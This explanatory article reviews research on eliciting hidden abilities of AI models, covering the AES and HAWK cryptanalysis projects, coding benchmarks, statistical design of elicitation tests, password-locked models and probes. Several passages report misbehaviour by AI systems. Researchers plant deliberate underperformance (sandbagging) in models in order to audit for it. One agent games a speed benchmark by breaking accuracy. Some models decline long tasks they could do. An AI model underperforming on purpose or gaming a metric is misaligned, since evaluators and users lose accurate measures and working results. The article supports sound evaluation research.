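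Anthropic reports no control run. The instructions, the scaffold and the amount of compute all changed after the first failures, and any of these changes could explain the later success. Isolating the effect of the messages would have required running the new scaffold for just as long without them.

A second project described by Anthropic suggests that encouragement from a person isn't always necessary. Another researcher used the same model to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The project also cost about $100,000, and the human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Two agents investigated the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other found a way to make it work. The second agent corrected the first's mistake of giving up too early, much as a fresh agent did in Fulcrum's handoffs.

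### Checking an answer that the agent had to find

Claude took about a week to find the AES method, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning the field, checking the result and preparing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because its code can recover a key from a small version of the scheme.

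The complete AES attack is too large to run, so the researchers tested its parts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that they ran the whole procedure on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. They also recovered all 50 planted keys from the full-size seven-round cipher, skipping the two infeasible steps. A computer-checked proof covers the central identity but not the entire attack.

A faster program is usually much easier to check, because its answers can be compared with those of a slower one. Telling an agent that a better solution exists makes such checks more important, because an agent that believes this has more reason both to keep producing candidates and to accept a bad one. Fulcrum knew its statement was realistic because it had tested prompts informed by the hidden list, while the AES researcher could only hope that a better attack existed.

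An agent that never doubts the statement that a better solution exists will search until the money runs out if there is none. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) calls the AES result noteworthy because new attacks on the cipher are rare, but considers it perhaps more significant that Claude found nothing stronger. More encouragement might have led to a stronger attack, or there might have been none to find.

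### Do models underrate themselves?

Encouragement failed in Fulcrum's "work harder" runs and accompanied success in the AES project, but the messages were quite different. The "work harder" message went to an agent that had already decided it was finished, and gave it no reason to think otherwise. The AES researcher implied that the problem was solvable and objected each time Claude moved to an easier one. The researcher's messages also led to a new scaffold in which later agents read what earlier ones had found. The AES project therefore resembles Fulcrum's successful combination of handoffs and a statement that a better solution exists more than it resembles the "work harder" runs.

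The blogger Sean Goedecke's *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026) offers a more general explanation, arguing that models often fail because they underestimate what they can do. On this view, models became able to solve hard research problems before they learned that they could, so they decline to try. The advice that follows is to insist on the hard problem, refuse an easier substitute, and reassure the model about its abilities.

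One of Goedecke's examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. DeepSeek-R1 worked out this number, then wrote that generating all the moves by hand was impossible, although a model can write out a thousand short moves. Older models also skipped most of the numbers when asked to count to 100. In Goedecke's view, the models were refusing to do the work, and earlier research mistook this for an inability to reason.

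Goedecke admits that it is hard to distinguish a model that underestimates how long an answer it can produce from one that has some information about its output limit. Another of his tests shows that a model that doesn't refuse a long task may still fail to complete it. After he removed the tendency to refuse from a small Qwen model, it attempted the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but went wrong about halfway through.

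For the AES project, there are at least three rival explanations:

- *More computing.* Even an idea that rarely comes up will probably appear if there are enough sessions. The messages may have worked only by keeping the sessions going.
- *A better scaffold.* Claude changed the instructions that its agents received, and later agents could build on the notes of earlier ones.
- *Information in the messages.* The researcher ruled out easy attacks and other ciphers, which narrowed the search and made clear what would count as success. Claude may have assumed at first that any reportable finding would do.

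Goedecke's explanation is compatible with these. A model that underestimates its ability will stop early, so messages that keep it working help by letting it use more computing. But these other explanations make the AES project weak evidence that reassurance matters, since a patient researcher with a bigger budget might have got the same result without reassuring the model.

GPT-5.5's improvement is better evidence, because Fulcrum changed only the prompt and left the label budget alone, though the model may have used more tokens, as Opus 4.6 did. Fulcrum told the agent that a good prompt existed, but didn't say the agent was cleverer than it thought. So the experiment supports part of Goedecke's view, that models give up on problems they could solve, but it doesn't show that they need moral support.

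Goedecke expects the problem to shrink as AI discoveries enter the training data and models come across them in their own research. If so, telling later models that a better solution exists may not have the same effect as it did on a model from early 2026.

### When the agent knows there is room for improvement

Telling an agent that a better solution exists can help only if the agent can then choose a better method and make it work. In an informal experiment, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, two models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Both considered starting the training on smaller images, and Claude Opus listed this in its plans, but neither tried it. They got most of their roughly 23% improvement by shortening the training. Another model, Claude Fable, used the smaller images to beat the previous record. Opus had recalled the winning idea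 without selecting it, as models sometimes do when writing single programs, even though it could have tested the idea at any time.

*FrontierOR* also tests how much an agent can improve through repeated attempts. An attempt succeeds if it roughly matches the Gurobi solver in no more time. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the best single-attempt result, succeeding on 51% of the test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised its programs, with 20 trial versions per task. Three search procedures raised the success rate to between 76% and 78%. The best, CORAL, used several agents with a shared memory.

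The agents could see how far their solutions were from Gurobi's, so whenever Gurobi's was better, they could tell that a better solution existed and roughly how much better it was. Every search had this feedback, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The agents improved mostly on what they could measure. CORAL's programs succeeded on 98% of the cases used during the search but only 78% of the held-out ones. On 7 of the 50 tasks, they did worse on held-out cases than the starting programs.

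For comparison, the researchers also reimplemented the specialised algorithms from the original papers, and these versions succeeded on 67% of the hard cases. Search did at least as well by this measure, though the reimplementations may be slower than the originals. An earlier version of *FrontierOR*, which covered fewer models, reported only 50% success with search on its hard tasks.

The benchmark's most interesting result on unused knowledge comes from a memorisation check, in which each model saw only the title of the paper behind each problem and had to describe the algorithm. For 103 of the 180 papers, Claude Fable 5 gave accurate details that another model judged it unlikely to have guessed from the title. Yet it succeeded on only 39% of the cases across all 180 tasks. Its rate was 42% on the tasks outside those 103 papers, which implies about 37% on the tasks whose published algorithms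 it could partly recall.

This suggests that Fable 5 has a lot of knowledge that the task description did not bring out. But the descriptions leave out the titles and technical terms, so Fable 5 may not have recognised the problems, or it may have recognised them and failed to write a working program. Adding the title to the task would help distinguish these explanations, although a title that names the method would be a hint.

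A related test suggests that recognising the mathematical structure isn't enough. Adding the exact mathematical formulation of the problem to the prompt for 50 tasks hardly changed the average success rate of five strong models, which went from 28.6% to 27.5%. Fable 5 gained 9 points, but GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly 8.

In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) still call it an open question whether agents can design algorithms that scale to realistic problems. They are organising a competition for January and February 2027, with hidden test cases and a final on problems from outside the benchmark. Agents in the final will therefore get less help from memory and won't be able to tune their programs to the cases used for scoring.

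Some agents fail even when told where to look. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Each task described a slow part of the code but did not reveal how a human expert had fixed it. To succeed, the agent had two hours to change the right part of the code and either come within 5% of the speed of the expert's version or beat it.

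| Agent | Model | Success on vLLM (39 tasks) | Success on SGLang (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% |
| TRAE-Agent | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% |

On vLLM, GPT-5 in TRAE-Agent changed the right part of the code in 34 of 39 tasks but succeeded in only 7. Nangia and colleagues conclude that agents usually understand the problem but fail to carry out the solution. The failures of execution are clear, but the evidence of understanding is weaker than it looks, because the prompt had already described the slow part and a change anywhere in the same module counted as correct. A single language model also made these judgments, and no human checked them.

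With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both scaffolds, Claude Code did much better than TRAE-Agent on vLLM and much worse on SGLang, though 15 tasks is a small sample. Claude Code tended to look for its own solutions, while TRAE-Agent more often arrived at the expert's approach. A researcher who tried only one scaffold could easily have misjudged the model's ability.

Speed alone was also a misleading measure. One agent's patch matched the expert's speed by changing unrelated code, but the accuracy of the language model it was supposed to speed up fell from 32% to 0% on a standard test.

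Three open-weight models produced no working improvement. GPT-OSS-120B tried to rewrite the libraries that vLLM depends on, then apologised repeatedly. GLM-4.7 made valid edits but never submitted them, because confusing error messages sent it into a loop. MiniMax-M2.1 repeated nearly the same plan thousands of times without using a tool. More persistence would not have helped it, because it never ran an experiment it could learn from.

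## Designing an elicitation test and reading its result

Most of the experiments described so far lack a comparison that would help distinguish knowledge the prompt elicited from knowledge it supplied. For example, Hadhoud and colleagues had no placebo, and Zhang and Kothari never supplied the algorithm. A test with four prompts includes both missing comparisons.

### Four prompts for the same problems

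The tester gives one model the same problems under each of four prompts, starting a new conversation each time. All four prompts include the maximum input size, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

1. The default prompt contains only the task.
2. The placebo prompt adds a request that has nothing to do with the method, such as "Before you write the program, restate the task and describe its inputs and outputs."
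3. The method-first prompt adds a question instead: "Before you write the program, say whether a faster method than the obvious one exists, and describe it."
4. The supplied-algorithm prompt describes the right algorithm in about as many words.

A program counts as efficient if it is correct and its running time grows no faster than that of the best known algorithm. Here are invented results for 100 problems:

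| Prompt | Efficient solutions | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | |
| Placebo | 45 | 5 |
| Method-first | 58 | 13 |
| Supplied algorithm | 75 | 17 |

The model recalled, selected and implemented an efficient algorithm on 40 problems without any help. It did so on five more when given extra text of any kind, and on another 13 when given the question about methods. Those 13 are the best evidence of knowledge that the model held but didn't use.

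Putting the algorithm in the prompt let the model solve 17 more problems. It could implement those algorithms but hadn't produced them when asked, either because it didn't know them or because the question was the wrong way to elicit them. The other 25 problems remained unsolved, which suggests that the model couldn't implement the algorithm or couldn't follow the description.

The elicitation gap in this example is 18 points, from 40 to 58. The five problems gained under the placebo count toward the gap because restating the task gave the model no new information. But a tester without a placebo would attribute all 18 points to the question about methods.

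This reading assumes that each prompt keeps every success of the prompt before it, which the totals can't confirm. The score would also rise from 45 to 58 if the method-first prompt led the model to solve 20 new problems and fail 7 it had solved before. The question would then have brought out more knowledge than the total suggests, while also causing some failures. Since the problems are the same, the tester can count the gains and losses. Some of these will be random, so it helps to run the default prompt twice and count how many results differ between the runs.

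A fifth prompt that asks only for an efficient program would show how much of the method-first gain comes from the mention of speed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid abilities in some models and another team tried to find them. The second team tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. Unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models with no hidden abilities by as much as serious elicitation attempts did. Different models also responded to different prompts. A tester should therefore run several unrelated prompts as placebos on the model under test, rather than rely on a placebo effect measured on another model.

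### How certain are 13 extra solutions?

With 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval for each share extends about 10 points either way, from 35 to 55% for the placebo and from 48 to 68% for the method-first prompt. The intervals overlap, but comparing them ignores that both prompts were tested on the same problems.

*McNemar's test* uses only the problems whose result changed between the two prompts. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The table shows what this implies for the example.

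| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Chance of a split this uneven | 95% interval for the net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method-first against placebo, no losses | 13 | 0 | 0.02% | 6 to 20 points |
| Method-first against placebo, some losses | 20 | 7 | 2% | 3 to 23 points |
| Placebo against default, no losses | 5 | 0 | 6% | 1 to 9 points |

The method-first gain is hard to attribute to chance in either version. The placebo gain is less certain, and the rough formula used for the intervals is unreliable with so few changes. To confirm that a model was hiding an ability, Taylor and colleagues used McNemar's test with 100 samples and also required a difference of at least 10 points.

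Running each problem several times reduces random variation, but the runs are not independent, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. If all five runs of each problem gave the same result, 500 programs would contain no more information than 100, and treating them as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

A *clustered bootstrap* handles this. The tester draws a random sample of problems with replacement, keeping all the runs of each problem together, and recomputes the difference. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the recomputed differences is the confidence interval. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used this method with three runs per question and 5,000 draws.

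### Equal budgets and repeated attempts

A model that describes a method before coding writes more text than one that starts coding immediately, and the extra computation might explain its better results. In the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved agents' results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, with no new information about the tasks. Extra tokens made no difference on a set of health questions, so a tester has to measure the effect of added computation and can't assume a standard correction.

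Every condition should have the same token budget, including any hidden reasoning. Equal limits aren't enough if the model stops early under the default prompt, so the tester should also record how many tokens the model uses. Running all the prompts at several budgets is better still. If the default prompt does as well with a larger budget, the eliciting question mostly reduced how much the model had to search.

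A model can spend a budget on one long attempt or on several short ones. The usual way to test short attempts is *best-of-k sampling*, in which the model writes k programs and the tester keeps the best. Suppose that answers to the method-first prompt are four times as long as default answers, and that 20% of default programs for some problem are efficient. The chance of at least one efficient program in four attempts is

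1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%

so a method-first prompt that succeeds 50% of the time easily beats one default attempt but not four.

This is a demanding control, because someone has to test the four programs to find the best, while the method-first prompt produces only one. If one method-first program does better than the best of four default programs, extra sampling can't explain the gain. If it does worse, the method-first prompt may still be useful to a programmer who has no good tests.

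With best-of-k sampling, even one efficient program among the default samples shows that the model can produce the algorithm without being asked. The tester should use the same k for every prompt when comparing success rates, because more attempts raise the success rate under any prompt.

### Choosing the problems

If a problem and its solution were in the training data, the model may recall the solution without knowing when the algorithm applies. Testers can reduce this risk by using new problems or, as Song and colleagues did, by changing old ones so that the original algorithm no longer works.

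A tester can also overestimate a prompt's effect by measuring it on the same problems used to choose the wording. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings that all have no effect, and each measured difference has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring wording will appear to help by about 7 points on average. Testing that wording on fresh problems removes this bias.

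The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the failure to use fresh problems one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network consists of nine countries, including the UK and the US, and the European Union. It suggests splitting the problems into three separate sets:

- two to five problems for exploring how the model behaves
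- 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the final result, which testers should not look at before then

With 100 problems in total, this would leave about 25 for the final result. A 13-point gain would then be about three problems, and three gains with no losses would happen by chance 25% of the time. To keep 100 problems for the final comparison, the tester would need about 400 in total. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of problems in each set is what matters. A tester who fixes the four prompts in advance needs few problems for tuning.

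Some of the problems should have an obvious solution that is already optimal. To add up a list of n numbers, for example, a program must read every number, so no method can beat O(n). If the model still reports that a faster method exists, its claims about other problems deserve less trust.

Suppose half the problems in a test have a faster method than the obvious one, and the other half don't. If a model claims to know a faster method on 90% of the first half and 40% of the second, at most 69% of its claims can be right. If it makes the false claim on only 5% of the second half, that limit rises to 95%. Testers can also use the problems with no faster method to measure how often asking for one leads a model to replace a good program with a worse one.

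A statement that a method exists would be false for these problems, so they are useful for testing whether a model disputes it or invents a method to satisfy the tester. A model that disputes it is more trustworthy.

### Eliciting or teaching?

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest an informal definition by which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the ability. In their example of translating French words into English, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to put a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

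A tester should credit the model only with the parts of the method that the prompt didn't contain. If the tester could add the same sentence to every problem in a varied set without knowing the solutions, that sentence can't reveal which algorithm a particular problem needs. The added text must also leave out any description of methods, because a textbook chapter on algorithms could be added to every problem too, and it would give the model the methods being tested.

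Here is the rule applied to three short prompts:

| Added text | Information it supplies | What an efficient program then shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a better algorithm?" | Speed matters, and a better method may exist | The model found the method and implemented it |
| "There is one." | A better method exists | The same, but not that the model could tell whether a better method existed |
| "Use dynamic programming." | The type of algorithm | The model worked out the details and implemented them, but didn't choose the type |

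Asking the model "Is there a better algorithm?" is elicitation, because the tester can ask it about any problem. Telling the model "There is one" gives it a fact about the problem but no part of the method, so the tester is still eliciting the algorithm, but is also teaching the model that the search is worthwhile. The messages in the AES project worked similarly.

The hint "use dynamic programming" leaves a lot to the model. In the knapsack problem, the model still has to work out that the program should store the best value for each combination of items considered and weight remaining. If the prompt also says this, the model has little left to do except write the code.

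Information theory gives a rough measure of how much each prompt tells the model. If a model assigns probability p to a statement, learning that it is true provides log₂(1/p) bits. Telling a model that a better method exists provides 1 bit if the model had assigned that a probability of 50%, and 0.15 bits if it had assigned 90%. Naming one of eight equally likely types of algorithm provides 3 bits. The number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is, though. In the digit-sum test, asking which result was most likely gave away the key observation without naming any algorithm.

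### Measuring what training adds

The same question arises when a tester trains a model on a few examples instead of changing its prompt. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that both can improve with more examples. The paper proposes measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during training.

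The measure treats a model's surprise at an answer as a number of bits. An answer to which the model gave probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one it was certain of costs none. During training, the tester records the cost of each answer just before the model learns from it. The *excess description length* (EDL) is the total of these costs minus what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

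EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer and L is the average cost of a new answer for the trained model.

Two hypothetical models both start at 8 bits per answer and reach 2 bits after training on 100 examples. One drops to 2 bits after a single example, so only its first answer takes more than 2 bits, and its EDL is 6 bits. The other improves by the same amount with every example, and its EDL is about 300 bits. Although their final results are identical, the first model looks much more like one that already had the ability.

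However, fast improvement doesn't prove that a model already had the knowledge. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can rule out many possible rules at once, so a model may learn something new from very little data. Early gains can also come from learning the answer format. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the measure on algorithms.

### Testing models with a planted skill

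In an ordinary test, nobody knows what a model could do with perfect elicitation, so nobody can say how much of its ability a method missed. Password-locked models solve this problem. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to bring the skill back without using the password. The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

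recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For programming, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Training it on one good solution, written by GPT-4, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The same was true for other tasks with long answers, including maths. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

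Training on examples from one area of maths also restored performance in the others, and the effect carried over to some extent between programming and maths. An example about one topic contains few of the facts needed for another, so this is good evidence that the training elicited skills instead of teaching them. A tester could look for hidden knowledge of algorithms in the same way, by training a model on one efficient sliding-window program and checking whether it then chose dynamic programming more often where that was the right method.

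The quality of the examples mattered. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models improved but often stayed well below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Training on answers from the weak model that the locked model already imitated slightly raised correctness on two of the four main tasks, even though the locked model should have had nothing to learn from them.

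When no good examples were available, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the locked model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but worked less well in maths, because the model had learned to imitate a very poor mathematician and rarely produced a correct answer that training could reinforce. Reinforcement learning would have the same problem with a model that almost never writes a fast algorithm.

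Prompting was much less reliable in tests by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One of their two locked models underperformed on a single set of tasks, scoring 13 points lower than when unlocked. The best prompting result the searchers reported recovered 8 of those points, or about 60%. The other locked model underperformed on many tasks, and prompting helped it less than it helped some ordinary models.

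Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of both locked models. In one model, the lock had hidden 13 points, but the training raised the score by about 35, roughly 270% of the hidden amount. The demonstration must therefore have done more than remove the lock. It may have taught the model something about the task, or brought out ability that the model didn't use even with the password.

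Ordinary models improved too, in some cases by 10 points. The clearest example of teaching was noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Scores were close to 100% in most cases, but they show only that the model could repeat a winning game.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., ICML 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on standard password-locked models and on models made harder to unlock by disrupting their internal processing of a task whenever the password was missing. Prompting could bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in both types of model, but only fine-tuning worked for code writing in the harder type. An elicitation method that succeeds on short-answer questions may therefore still fail on writing programs.

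### How planted skills differ from natural ones

A password lock can be a simple rule inside the model to perform well if the prompt contains the password and badly otherwise. A natural default probably depends on many features of the prompt, as Narula and colleagues' cues suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues list two more differences. They first trained the strong version for the task, so the hidden skill was fresh and prominent. Their locked models also still made real attempts at each task, which reinforcement learning could reward. A naturally hidden skill might lack both advantages and be harder to recover.

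In a small artificial task, models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. The number was still small, but the difference suggests that the usual method, which adds the lock late in training, somewhat understates how many examples are needed.

In another way, unused algorithms should be easier to elicit than the hidden abilities of a password-locked model. A locked model has learned to perform badly on every prompt without the password, even one that asks it to do better. A model that writes a slow program by default has usually had no such training, and mentioning speed is often enough to change its choice. Prompting may therefore work here despite its poor record on locked models.

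### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the prompt from these numbers. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property, whether or not the property appears in the model's output.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to classify requests that might need external tools by three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. The probes read the hidden states just before the model began its answer. They also showed the same models four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words. The table gives the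 share of 920 requests for which all three properties were classified correctly with each method.

| Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the models saw four. Classifiers with the same training that used only the text of the requests, not the models' hidden states, scored 83 to 86%. For Llama, that accounts for 18 points of the 26-point gap between the probe and the model. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning how the researchers labelled the requests, rather than from knowledge the model holds but does not express.

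Better evidence that hidden states contain information the text-only classifiers miss comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report called "Current Stock" but already included the requested number. The probes got all three properties right on 58 to 62% of these requests, compared with at most 39% for the text-only classifiers.

Choo and colleagues didn't study algorithms or test whether the models use the information that the probes found. They note that other prompts might close the gap. To study algorithms in a similar way, researchers could train a probe to predict the best type of algorithm for a problem, then apply it to problems where the model goes on to use brute force. A correct prediction would suggest that the model had represented the better option, provided the probe beat a classifier given only the problem text. To show that this information affects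 the model's choice, researchers would have to alter the hidden states and see whether the algorithm changed.

### What the scores mean for capability evaluation

An elicited score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as long as the prompt didn't supply the answer and the tests caught bad programs. In the invented example, the model could produce efficient solutions to at least 58 of the 100 problems without being told the algorithm. Another prompt or a larger budget might raise that number. According to Starace, the evaluation organisation METR treats its estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as lower bounds for this reason. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, so any difference between models may come partly from the tuning.

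The bound can be far from the best achievable score. Starace tested five models on general assistant tasks, each with three scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures cuts it to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so its structure may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the scaffold, so these results give little support to the idea that elicitation will stop mattering as models improve.

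A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. If a model writes no efficient program in 60 independent attempts at a problem with the same prompt, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate for that problem and prompt is below about 5%. The model might still succeed with a different prompt, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues consider it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability. The tester should also read the failed programs, since a program can use the right algorithm and still fail because of a bug, such as mishandling empty input.

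Low token limits make failures even less informative. The AI Security Institute found that agents first solved about 8% of its security tasks only after using at least ten million tokens. With a smaller limit, those tasks would have seemed beyond the models. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is a lower bound on ability. If the rate has leveled off, the score is better evidence of a limit on ability, but only with the prompt and scaffold tested.

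Whether the default or elicited score is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose programmers will paste in plain task descriptions needs the default score, which is about 40 efficient solutions in the example. Someone assessing what a determined user could achieve needs the elicited score of 58 or more. If that user could look up the right algorithm, the score of 75 is also relevant, although it is a poor measure of what the model knew.

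The purpose of the test also determines whether every model should receive the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring all models' answers the same way but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find what each model can do. A shared prompt may suit one model and handicap another. But if testers spend a week improving the prompt for one model and an hour on the next, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in effort.

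The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers log every change to the prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the results. The log should also include the model version, the provider and the amount of reasoning allowed. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and report both negative and positive results. Readers can judge a successful result better if they know that 30 prompts failed before one worked, and they can use the log to see which prompts are still untried.
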